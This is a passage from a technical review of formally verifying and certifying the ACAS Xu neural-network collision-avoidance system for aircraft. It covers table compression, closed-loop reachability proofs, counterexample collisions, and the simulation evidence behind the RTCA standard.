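| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Agreement of the combined system at grid points | 100% | 100% |

Agreement at two neighbouring grid points doesn't guarantee agreement between them. Suppose the table advises a turn when the intruder is at 1,000 ft and also at 2,000 ft. A network with two ReLU units could compute the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for a turn as

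(max(0, *x* − 1,500) + max(0, 1,500 − *x*)) / 500 − 0.5

where *x* is the distance in feet. The result is 0.5 at both grid points, so "clear of conflict" costs more and the network correctly advises a turn. At 1,500 ft it is −0.5, and the network advises "clear of conflict". It does so everywhere between 1,250 and 1,750 ft. A check of the grid points would find no errors, while a check of the whole box would find this one.

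The DLR system avoids the gap by rounding each measured state to the nearest grid point before it looks up the stored corrections or runs the network, so every input is one the team has checked. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) also rounds inputs, which makes it easier to verify networks that compress such tables. If the tests run on the same hardware and software as the aircraft, rounding also avoids the differences in floating-point arithmetic that can undermine a solver's proof.

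HCAS has a grid point for every 9° of bearing, so the rounding can change the intruder's direction by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 21,000 ft, a 4.5° change moves the intruder about 1,650 ft sideways, more than three times the horizontal limit for an NMAC. The combined system still agrees perfectly with a table that uses the nearest grid point, but it may disagree with one that interpolates between grid points. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee over continuous regions to future work.

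Their networks also learn only which advisory is best, because this made them more accurate, so they cannot supply the scores that ACAS X averages when the intruder's position is uncertain. To replace the table inside ACAS X, networks would have to output scores, and someone would have to check that the advisory stays the same after ACAS X averages those scores and adds online costs.

The memory savings look large because Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. A plain list with one byte per grid point would hold all their advisories in about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than the combined systems take. The team estimates that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB.

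Compression matters more at full scale. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 ft/s, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. The team estimates that a similarly fine grid over the full range would have about 1.2 billion states per network, about 20,000 times as many as HCAS. The team presents its results as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for certified ACAS X.

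### How this fits aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in a series of concept papers. Issue 02 covers applications that assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2). In it, EASA develops the idea of *learning assurance*, which means evidence that training has produced a model that meets its requirements and will also meet them on inputs that were not in the training data.

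For most networks, performance on new inputs is the hardest part to guarantee. Statistical theory can bound how much worse a model will do on them than on its training data, but Issue 02 acknowledges that these bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that their approach removes the problem, because the table is finite and they check all of it. They also count this check as the verification against requirements that Issue 02 requires for both the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft. Their argument is sound for the rounded inputs, but the claim that the check meets the guidance is their own interpretation, not a ruling by EASA.

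EASA (2026) has released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, with comments due by 12 August 2026. It adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, and Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Christensen and colleagues expect their argument to hold under the new version, although EASA has renumbered the objectives and split the one on new inputs into two. They think that the statistical limits are still too loose to meet the objective for a guarantee in advance, but that their exhaustive check meets the one for verification afterwards.

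EASA has also begun formal rulemaking in response to the EU's AI Act. In its notice of proposed amendment 2025-07, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*).

ARP6983 / ED-324, an industry standard for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning, is closer to completion. A joint committee of SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but by late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still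 listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A supporting document on use cases is due in mid-2027.

*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) uses the committee's unfinished work to build an *assurance case* for the ACAS Xu hybrid. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. The paper warns that parts of the argument may have to change to conform to the final standard.

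### What carries over from the table

Exact agreement lets engineers reuse the evidence for the table if the rest of the system stays the same. For example, results from a safety study that simulated a table with interpolation don't automatically apply to a hybrid that rounds each state to the nearest grid point. Damour and colleagues therefore planned simulations to compare the hybrid's behaviour with the table's, even though they had verified the networks against the table.

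A network that agrees with the table also has the table's defects. If a network exactly matched the table in the prototype that Kouskoulas and colleagues tested, it would cause the same NMACs, and the proof of agreement would still be correct. Exact agreement also rules out improvements on the table. In the encounter where the networks of Julian and colleagues alerted seven seconds earlier than the table, an exact copy of the table would have alerted late, and the NMAC would have occurred.

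A proof that the network agrees with the table adds no independent evidence of safety. If the evidence for the table leaves a 5% chance that it misses its safety target, then after a perfect proof of agreement, the network also has a 5% chance of missing it. Without the proof, engineers would also have to allow for the network's own errors, and the proof removes only that doubt.

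## Do proofs about single decisions make the whole flight safe?

Proofs about single decisions do not, in general, show that the whole flight is safe. Property 3 is true of all five prototype networks that run when two aircraft are at the same altitude, yet together those networks can steer the ownship into an NMAC, because each advisory affects both the next input and the choice of the next network.

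Bak and Tran therefore studied *paths*, which are sequences of states one second apart, linked by the advisories the networks give. Each path begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, where the networks are not yet active, and with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory. A path is *unsafe* if it ends in an NMAC. The closed loop is safe if no unsafe path exists for any permitted combination of positions, headings and speeds.

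### Searching forwards and backwards

There are infinitely many paths, so verification methods follow whole sets of states at once. *Forward reachability* starts with every permitted initial state and computes every state that could follow one second later, then two seconds later, and so on. If none of these sets contains an NMAC, the system is safe.

The exact sets soon become too complicated to compute, so most methods replace them with larger, simpler ones. A proof of safety remains valid because the larger set contains every real flight, but it may also contain flights that can't happen. Suppose a method divides altitude into cells 100 ft deep, and an aircraft climbs at 30 ft per second from somewhere between 0 and 100 ft. After one second it is between 30 and 130 ft, so the method marks the two lowest cells as reachable. For the next second, the method assumes the aircraft could start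 anywhere in those two cells, including at 0 ft. However long the calculation runs, it therefore never rules out that the aircraft is still in the lowest cell. Smaller cells reduce the error but take longer to check.

*Backward reachability* starts with the NMACs and computes which earlier states could have led to them. If those states include a permitted starting state, the method has found an unsafe path.

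### How Bak and Tran searched

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight, and an ownship that turns immediately at exactly the advised rate. They also assumed that each aircraft keeps a constant speed, from 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the ownship and up to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder.

Rounding the state before the network runs makes the search finite. This step is called *state quantisation*. The first attempt rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5°. The aircraft still move smoothly, but the networks receive only rounded values.

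They then divided the possible NMACs into 1,267,200 groups according to position, heading, speeds, previous advisory, and whether the aircraft had been at different altitudes. For each group, the search repeats three steps:

1. Take the last advisory, such as a weak right turn, and compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. For a fixed turn rate the equations are linear, so the result is exact.
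2. Run the five networks that could have been in use on every rounded state in that region, and keep only the states where a network does advise a weak right turn.
3. If a remaining state is more than 60,760 ft out, report an unsafe path. If no states remain, the group is unreachable. Otherwise, go back another second.

Step 2 only runs the networks on a finite list of inputs, so it needs no solver, and the size of the networks hardly matters.

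An unsafe path in the rounded system may not exist in the original one, so Bak and Tran replayed each starting state with the original networks. If the aircraft stayed apart, they made the rounding finer and searched again. They proved that this procedure must end by either showing that the rounded system is safe or finding an unsafe path in the original system. It usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute.

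### Four collisions

Bak and Tran published second-by-second traces of four of these collisions. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if neither aircraft had turned, as calculated from the starting positions and speeds in the traces.

| | Slow ownship | Tail chase | Fast ownship | Slower intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownship speed | 140 ft/s (83 knots) | 114 ft/s (68 knots) | 964 ft/s (571 knots) | 111 ft/s (66 knots) |
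| Intruder speed | 1,113 ft/s (660 knots) | 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) | 1,198 ft/s (710 knots) | 390 ft/s (231 knots) |
| Time from start to NMAC | 58 s | 61 s | 75 s | 159 s |
| Closest distance without any turns | About 490 ft | About 4,260 ft | About 4,740 ft, while still vertically separated | About 75 ft |

In the slow-ownship case, the intruder approaches from the front left. The network advises a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, and the ownship keeps turning right for 56 seconds until the aircraft are about 300 ft apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have prevented the collision by allowing an earlier turn, or that a "do not turn" advisory might help.

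The trace shows that the collision was avoidable without either change. If the ownship had begun a weak left turn at the same moment and held it, its turn radius would have been about 5,360 ft. The aircraft would have been closest 48.5 seconds into the turn, about 2,750 ft apart. A "do not turn" advisory would not have helped, since flying straight would also have led to an NMAC, though only just.

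The network therefore had enough time but turned the ownship the wrong way. The intruder was crossing from left to right, and the right turn took the ownship in the same direction. By the end, their headings differed by only 9° and the intruder was overtaking from behind at eight times the ownship's speed. Each right turn looks sensible on its own, because it was away from an intruder on the left. One of the ten Reluplex properties even requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

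In the tail chase, the system causes the collision. The intruder comes from behind and to the left, and would pass more than 4,000 ft away if the ownship flew straight. The networks output "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then turn the ownship right by nearly 90°, into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran call this case particularly concerning because a system can have a good risk ratio and still induce NMACs like this one.

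The fast-ownship case is also an induced NMAC, and shows how turns can prolong an encounter. The aircraft started at different altitudes and had 75 seconds until they lost vertical separation. If both had flown straight, they would have passed each other after 39 seconds and been about 56,000 ft apart when vertical separation ended. Instead, the ownship turned until it was flying in almost the same direction as the intruder, which kept them close. They were 498.5 ft apart when vertical separation ended, just inside the 500 ft NMAC limit.

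The slower-intruder case has the most ordinary speeds of the four, and it points to a flaw in how the networks represent angles. They take the intruder's bearing as a number from −180° to 180°. Both ends of this range mean "directly behind", but as inputs they are as far apart as possible. Seventeen seconds before the NMAC, the bearing passes from one end to the other, and the advisory changes from weak left to strong right although the intruder has barely moved relative to the ownship. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the NMAC. Giving the network the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side would remove the jump in bearing, but the relative heading would still have one.

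In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues had followed these networks forward from ten selected encounters, including tail chases and a head-on approach. They found no NMACs, even with some uncertainty in the starting positions. But each encounter had fixed speeds and covered only a small region, so the system could still fail in other encounters. The networks also chose an advisory every two seconds instead of every second.

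### The speeds at which the rounded system is safe

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship limited to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s (about 590 to 710 knots). They also used finer rounding, of 250 ft for positions and 50 ft/s for speeds. The search checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and found no unsafe path. The proof failed for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, where the search found the fast-ownship collision.

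The guarantee applies only to the rounded system, which an engineer could build by adding the rounding step. The original networks might still have an unsafe path at these speeds, though few unmanned aircraft fly this fast.

The search also checks for an NMAC only once a second, so it can miss one that occurs between checks. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 ft/s each can be 1,200 ft apart at one check, collide half a second later, and be 1,200 ft apart again at the next check. Bak and Tran note that slightly enlarging the sets would extend the method to continuous time, but their proof doesn't do this.

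### What random simulation misses

Bak and Tran also tested whether ordinary simulation would have found the failures. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million flights with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with the aircraft losing vertical separation during the flight. They chose starting positions, headings and speeds at random, with every permitted value equally likely.

| | Same altitude | Different altitudes at first |
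|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe paths per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe path, random simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe path, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

An average of 0.07 unsafe paths per batch means seven in 150 million flights, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. A developer who ran a single batch would probably have concluded that the system had no such failures.

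In the unsafe flights at the same altitude, the ownship averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder 998 ft/s. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two speeds, but its figures are clear.) The rates of unsafe flights are not estimates of risk in real airspace, where an intruder is much more likely to fly at 300 ft/s than at 1,100 ft/s.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, also simulated intruders that turn. In a million random flights at the same altitude, they found about 8 collisions with intruders that flew straight, and between about 410 and 600 with intruders that held a constant turn. They don't report how many collisions would have happened without the system, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is due to the networks, but the results do show that assuming intruders fly straight underestimates the risk of collision.

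Sheikhi and Bak judged that the tools of 2023 could not check the original networks over the full range of conditions. Counterexamples had already shown that the prototype networks are not safe from every starting situation, so the remaining task is to find out which starting situations are safe.

### The guarantee for HCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used forward reachability to prove that HCAS avoids every NMAC under narrower conditions. They assumed that the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and turns at exactly the advised rate, and that the intruder flies straight at 185 ft/s.

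One safety proof for whole encounters divides the possible positions and headings into 74.1 million cells. The verification tool ReluVal worked out which advisories each of the 40 networks could give in each cell, which took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. A second calculation tracks which cells the aircraft could reach. It starts 80 seconds before they lose vertical separation, with every cell marked as reachable. Each step moves the aircraft forward one second and adds new intruders at the edge of sensor range. By the time vertical separation ends, the aircraft using ACAS Xu has turned in ways that leave a region around it that no intruder can reach. After another 115 seconds the set of reachable cells stops changing, so the guarantee has no time limit.

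Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, object that this type of calculation considers only separate instants, so it is not fully sound. Their method follows the motion continuously and allows the controller up to a second to compute each advisory. They applied it to the ACAS Xu networks with aircraft speeds fixed at 700 and 600 ft/s.

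Their objection is correct, but the gap between checks is harmless for HCAS at these speeds. Julian and Kochenderfer proved a separation of 1,046 ft, and the aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 ft/s. The aircraft can therefore come only about 190 ft closer between two checks, which leaves them more than 850 ft apart.

The guarantee is much more sensitive to turn rate, and the proof failed when the aircraft could deviate even slightly from the assumed rates. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the alert penalty in the MDP and retrained the networks. The new networks were safe when either aircraft deviated by up to 0.2 degrees per second, but they gave more alerts. The MDP itself allows the intruder to turn at up to 1 degree per second, five times the deviation the proof covers.

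The proof no longer held when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed position errors of up to 5% of the distance. Many cells then permitted both a strong left and a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory, so the system might keep reversing its advice until an NMAC occurred. They suggest a heavier penalty for reversals or an online cost that prevents more than one reversal, but they didn't prove that either would work for HCAS.

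Bak and Tran later checked the larger prototype networks at the same pair of speeds and proved the rounded system safe. The proof took 60.6 seconds and used at most about two hours of processor time. The prototype networks can therefore be safe at one pair of speeds, at least with rounding, and unsafe at others.

### Late pilots and VCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer tested pilot delay only on VCAS, with an intruder in level flight. If the pilot responds immediately, the proof holds even when the pilot's vertical acceleration differs from the assumed value by as much as 5 ft/s² in either direction. This is a large margin compared with the nominal 12.2 ft/s² for a first climb or descent.

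The guarantee no longer holds with a delay of up to three seconds. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, a 2019 paper on the same system, explains how a pilot can end up following outdated advice. Suppose the ownship is slightly below the intruder and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the ownship is above the intruder, the network advises a climb instead. The pilot now begins the descent advised a few seconds earlier, back towards the intruder, even though each advisory was reasonable for the position at the time.

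Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee by adding a rule against a second reversal. The ACAS Xa team had made a similar change to help pilots trust the system. In this model the rule also improves safety, because a pilot who responds late will eventually be following the current advice if it stays the same.

These proofs fail if an NMAC is possible, however unlikely, so they need narrower limits on motion than the MDP. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead seeks probabilistic guarantees for VCAS networks.

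### Single decisions that do protect the whole flight

A proof about single decisions can cover the whole flight if it shows that every permitted decision preserves an *invariant*, a condition that rules out a collision for as long as it holds.

Cruise control is a simpler example. A car is closing on the one ahead at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop closing. The invariant is that the gap is at least the distance needed to stop closing. If the controller decides every tenth of a second, coasting between decisions shortens the gap by 2 m. It may therefore coast when the gap is 50 m, but at 41 m it must brake. If every decision follows this rule, the invariant holds after any number of decisions.

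Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. It starts with a set of permitted decisions and an existing proof that they are safe under continuous motion. From this it derives the open-loop property that the network chooses a permitted decision in every state that satisfies the proof's invariant. If a network has this property, the closed loop is safe for unlimited time. For VCAS, the permitted decisions come from the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues.

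These regions have curved edges, but most network verification tools can handle only straight ones. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues replaced the curves with straight lines and found thousands of unsafe advisories. Teuber and colleagues' method, Mosaic, also starts with straight lines but then checks each apparent counterexample against the exact curve. It also combines related cases. For one network, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, while a simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion.

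Teuber and colleagues tested eight VCAS networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict", against an intruder in level flight. Only the networks used after "Do Not Climb" and "Do Not Descend" were safe. Each of the other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, the network reverses this to a descent, and an NMAC follows six seconds later.

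The failures are consistent with the earlier proof for VCAS, because Julian and Kochenderfer followed only the states that the networks' advice can lead to, while VerSAILLE tests every state that satisfies the invariant, including some that this advice might never lead to. The two studies also used networks of different sizes.

Even the two positive results are narrow. The analysis doesn't cover "clear of conflict" advisories, so a network that always gave that advisory would pass. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both networks when they let the intruder climb or descend. The previous advisory also determines which network is used next. If one of the safe networks advises a climb, one of the six unsafe networks produces the next advisory, so the two proofs don't make the complete system safe.

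Later work has improved parts of this method. The ACAS X safe regions can be written as a condition on all future times or as an explicit formula that a controller can evaluate quickly. Researchers previously had to transfer the safety proof from one form to the other by hand, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to do this with general proof rules. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to a car on a single lane and proved that the car avoids collisions on trips of any length if it follows the permitted decisions. They also found that the case study's specification didn't match its simulator.

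The 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues and Christensen and colleagues still concern single decisions, not whole flights.

### Comparing the assumptions

| | Bak and Tran | Julian and Kochenderfer, HCAS | Julian and Kochenderfer, VCAS | Teuber and colleagues, VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype networks with rounded inputs | Original or retrained networks | Networks, with an extra rule if the pilot is late | Eight separate networks |
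| Ownship | 1,000–1,200 ft/s | 200 ft/s | Any vertical rate up to 2,500 ft/min | Any vertical rate up to 6,000 ft/min |
| Intruder | Straight, up to 1,200 ft/s | Straight at 185 ft/s, or turning at up to 0.2°/s after retraining | Level flight | Level flight |
| Response to advisories | Immediate and exact | Immediate and exact, or within 0.2°/s after retraining | Immediate and within 5 ft/s², or up to 3 s late with exact acceleration | At least a set minimum acceleration |
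| Sensor error | None | None; the proof failed with 5% | None | None |
| When it checks for an NMAC | Once a second | Once a second | Once a second | Continuously |
| Result | Safe | Safe | Safe | Two networks safe and six unsafe, ignoring "clear of conflict" |

All of these proofs assume no sensor error and limit how the intruder can manoeuvre. Better tools could probably relax the assumption about sensors, but some limit on the intruder is unavoidable.

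### Why the intruder needs limits

No controller, whether a table, a network or a pilot, can guarantee safety against every faster, hostile intruder. Suppose the intruder always flies straight towards the ownship. If the ownship flies directly away, the gap shrinks at the difference between their speeds, and on any other course it shrinks faster. With the ownship at 200 ft/s, the intruder at 250 ft/s and an initial gap of 50,000 ft, the intruder comes within 500 ft after at most 49,500 / 50 = 990 seconds, or about 16 and a half minutes.

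The argument assumes that the intruder can turn and climb well enough to keep pointing at the ownship. A fast aircraft that turns less tightly might overshoot. Julian and Kochenderfer say their method can't guarantee safety if the intruder has at least as much control authority as the ownship. They could not verify HCAS even with equal speeds and an intruder that didn't turn, because approximation errors let the intruder get closer in the calculation than it could in reality.

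It is possible to guarantee safety against a hostile intruder if the intruder is less agile than the ownship. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues studied a simplified game in which two aircraft approach each other at equal horizontal speeds. The intruder tries to hit the ownship but has at most three-quarters of the ownship's vertical acceleration. The researchers called a state *critical* if the ownship can still escape, but only by choosing the right acceleration now. A network that chooses correctly in every critical state avoids all collisions.

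Only 185,000 of the model's 23.2 million cells were critical, so the team had to check less than 1% of them. The team proved that a small trained network was safe in 21,400 of the critical cells, but over 90% of the remaining critical cells contained a counterexample. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cell, so most simulated flights would not have tested the decisions that safety depended on.

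## How did the ACAS Xu standard show that the system is safe enough?

The safety evidence for DO-386 / ED-275 came mainly from simulation. Analysts ran the complete ACAS Xu algorithm, using its tables rather than the prototype networks, on hundreds of millions of simulated encounters. They compared the results with those of two existing systems and investigated the situations where ACAS Xu did worse.

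### What the committees approved

A *minimum operational performance standard* (MOPS) describes what a piece of avionics is for, where it should operate, how well it must perform and how to test it. Katz and colleagues explain in their 2025 review that regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions reach consensus on the standard. A regulator then adopts it, sometimes with changes, in an order to manufacturers. In the United States, this is called a Technical Standard Order (TSO). Installing the equipment on a particular type of aircraft requires further approval.

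The ACAS Xu standard prescribes the algorithm itself, as code in the programming language Julia. In contrast, DO-365, the US standard for *detect-and-avoid* systems, sets performance requirements and leaves the choice of algorithm open. These systems help a remote pilot, who can't look out from the cockpit, stay well clear of other traffic. Many also give last-resort advice to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu does both, but the scope statement of RTCA's ACAS Xu standard covers only en route airspace, so the 2020 edition doesn't meet the requirements for flight near airports.

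A joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE wrote the standard and released the draft for final review in March 2020, according to the minutes of that month's meeting, RTCA's *Special Committee 147* (2020). Reviewers sent in nearly 900 comments, about 100 of them high priority, but no reviewer formally refused to concur. Some comments exposed errors in the algorithm. One fix corrected how the algorithm looked up entries in the table for coordinating turns. Another dealt with rounding in a function that handles angles, a problem reviewers noticed when they ran the algorithm in languages other than Julia.

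After these changes, analysts presented new test results at a plenary meeting on 9 September 2020. The minutes, also titled *Special Committee 147* (RTCA, 2020), are the fullest public account of the evidence. The committee approved the standard without objection, and RTCA published it on 17 December.

### Better than what?

The main comparison was with DAIDALUS, a detect-and-avoid algorithm that NASA developed as a reference for DO-365. DAIDALUS projects the paths of other aircraft in straight lines for up to three minutes and shows the pilot which headings, altitudes and speeds would lead to a conflict. The pilot then chooses among the rest (Davies and Wu, 2018, *Comparative Analysis of ACAS-Xu and DAIDALUS Detect-and-Avoid Systems*). In the simulations, the aircraft with DAIDALUS also had TCAS as a last resort.

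Analysts sorted each failure to stay well clear into one of four levels of severity. ACAS Xu let aircraft come closer than intended more often than DAIDALUS did, but the extra failures were at the two mildest levels, and it had fewer at the two most serious, "major" and "hazardous". The committee accepted this trade-off because it wanted alerts at times that suited normal operations. Both systems met all the safety guidelines. In simulations based on recorded US traffic, ACAS Xu gave far fewer warning alerts per encounter than DAIDALUS, but a few more late alerts of a milder kind.

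To count as safe enough, ACAS Xu thus had to keep the probability of each level of severity below a fixed limit and compare well with systems already in use or accepted as a reference. Some modelling errors cancel in such a comparison, as they do in a risk ratio, but it can't reveal a mistake that affects both systems equally. For example, the simulated pilots always responded five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one.

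### Large samples and difficult encounters

Michael Owen of MIT Lincoln Laboratory presented graphs of the risk ratio for aircraft of differing agility, each based on 300 million simulated encounters. The graphs covered several kinds of sensor, different pilot delays, and intruders with and without a collision avoidance system. The risk ratio changed little with agility. In some cases it was lower for less agile aircraft, because ACAS Xu is more sensitive when the ownship can't turn quickly, though this also causes more alerts.

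Random error hardly matters with samples this large. If one point on a graph uses only 3 million of the encounters, and 100 in a million end in an NMAC, the point is based on 300 NMACs and its typical random error is about 6%.

The choice of encounters matters more, because all 300 million came from Lincoln's correlated model, which leaves out aircraft without transponders. Some of the graphs show runs in which the ownship detected the intruder by radar, as it would have to with a glider that has no transponder. But these runs still used the traffic patterns of aircraft under air traffic control, so they are weak evidence about gliders.

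Random sampling also produces few of the hardest encounters. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory therefore generated deliberately difficult encounters in 10 vertical and 13 horizontal classes. The horizontal classes combine parallel and crossing tracks. Other tests involved several aircraft at once or aircraft that climb poorly. The table summarises the results from RTCA's minutes.

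| Test | Encounters | Result for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft of differing agility | 300 million per graph | Risk ratio changed little with agility |
| Difficult geometries | 10 vertical and 13 horizontal classes | Fewer NMACs than TCAS and DAIDALUS in most classes |
| Several aircraft at once | 250,000 in each of two artificial arrangements, plus a set based on the Los Angeles area | Far fewer NMACs than TCAS, but some Los Angeles encounters remained unresolved |
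| Crossing encounters with little ability to climb | 100,000 | As many NMACs as TCAS or fewer; an improvement on the previous version in all but one configuration |
| Aircraft that climb and turn slowly | Several combinations of aircraft | Fewer NMACs than TCAS, but more than DAIDALUS in some classes with an unequipped intruder |

In the comparison with DAIDALUS, the simulated ACAS Xu pilot ignored all guidance about staying well clear and reacted only to collision avoidance advisories. The DAIDALUS pilot also reacted to warnings, which came about 15 seconds earlier on average. The analysts attributed DAIDALUS's better results in some types of encounter to this head start. That explanation is plausible, and it makes ACAS Xu's better results in other types more impressive. It also means that ACAS Xu is at a disadvantage in the encounters where DAIDALUS did better if its pilot waits for the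 last-resort advisory.

The analysts looked at individual failures as well as totals. In one failure, the intruder was turning, the sensor data were noisy, and the ownship turned right and got closer to the intruder. The analysts judged that this and similar groups of failures had little significance.

### Coordinated turns and the two classes that got worse

When both aircraft have ACAS Xu, they can coordinate their turns. Edwin Lorenzo of the Johns Hopkins laboratory tested whether this helps by simulating the 13 horizontal classes with and without coordination. The simulated pilots ignored all vertical advisories, so that only the turns could prevent an NMAC.

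Coordination reduced the total number of NMACs by 45.6%. It reduced them in 11 classes but increased them in the other two, H3 and H8, by an average of 15.9%.

The analysts gave several reasons for not treating the increase as a problem. In H3, the additional NMACs were mostly at airspeeds below 100 ft/s (59 knots), which they considered too slow to be realistic. The NMACs in H8 had no such pattern. From individual examples, the analysts concluded that the remaining failures generally came from the choice of turn, not the coordination message. Neither class was a "hot spot", which they defined as a class with more than 50 NMACs and an increase of more than 25%.

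There are good reasons to set such results aside. Designed encounters show what can go wrong but not how often. If developers change the costs to improve results in a rare geometry, they may worsen them in a common one. Small counts also vary by chance, so a 30% rise from 20 to 26 NMACs is weak evidence of a real difference. The low speeds also matter less for coordination than elsewhere, because only equipped aircraft coordinate. Most gliders and balloons lack the equipment, and the committee is developing a separate variant, ACAS Xr, for helicopters and other aircraft that take off vertically.

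But the analysts classed the slow encounters as unrealistic only after seeing the failures in them. The 45.6% covers all the encounters, so it includes any slow ones in which coordination helped. A consistent analysis would remove slow encounters from every class and recalculate the total. The ACAS Xu tables also cover speeds down to zero, so an aircraft at 50 knots is within the design. The failures caused by the choice of turn may not be evidence against coordination, but they are still failures of ACAS Xu.

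The hot-spot threshold has a similar weakness. If NMACs in a class rose by 240, from 1,000 to 1,240, the class would not count as a hot spot because the increase would be only 24%. A class whose NMACs quadrupled from 10 to 40 would not count either.

Even so, the decision to keep coordination was sound. The total fell by 45.6% with H3 and H8 included, so the total for the other 11 classes must have fallen by more. Coordination would do harm overall only if geometries like H3 and H8 accounted for at least 0.456 / (0.456 + 0.159), or about 74%, of the NMACs that would happen without it. That seems very unlikely. The two classes remain a known weakness, and an encounter model could estimate how often such geometries occur.

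### Unresolved and induced near misses

The total number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) can fall even if the system causes new ones in some encounters. NMACs that the system causes are called *induced*, and those it fails to prevent are called *unresolved*. Analysts can tell them apart by simulating each encounter twice, once with the system and once without.

Suppose that, without the system, 1,000 in a million encounters end in an NMAC. With the system, 80 of those 1,000 still do (unresolved NMACs), and the system causes 20 new ones (induced NMACs).

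| | NMAC without the system | No NMAC without the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC with the system | 80 (unresolved) | 20 (induced) | 100 |
| No NMAC with the system | 920 | 998,980 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The risk ratio is 100 / 1,000, or 0.10. Of this, 0.08 is unresolved risk and 0.02 is induced risk. The system prevents 92% of the original NMACs but causes 20 new ones, so the overall reduction is 90%.

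A second system with 40 unresolved and 60 induced NMACs would have the same risk ratio. It prevents more of the original NMACs but endangers three times as many aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely, as in the tail chase Bak and Tran found. Pilots and regulators may well prefer the first system.

The two kinds of risk also respond differently to changes in traffic. If only 500 in a million encounters were heading for an NMAC, the first system would leave about 40 unresolved. It would still induce about 20 NMACs, because nearly all the encounters in which it can induce one would remain. Its risk ratio would rise to 60 / 500, or 0.12, although the system had not changed. The second system's ratio would rise from 0.10 to 0.16.

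RTCA's minutes give risk ratios and comparisons of NMAC counts but don't separate unresolved NMACs from induced ones. The distinction could matter a good deal for ACAS Xu, because a large share of the NMACs in the early tests of ACAS Xa were induced.

### What a run without failures supports

A simulation with no NMACs doesn't show that the probability of an NMAC is zero. If the probability is *p* in each encounter, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

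| Encounters without an NMAC | 95% upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

A million encounters without an NMAC therefore offer limited reassurance. At Lincoln's rate of about one encounter per 50 flight hours, 3 NMACs per million encounters would mean one NMAC in roughly 17 million flight hours. A fleet flying 75 million hours a year, as the world's jets do, would have between four and five NMACs a year.

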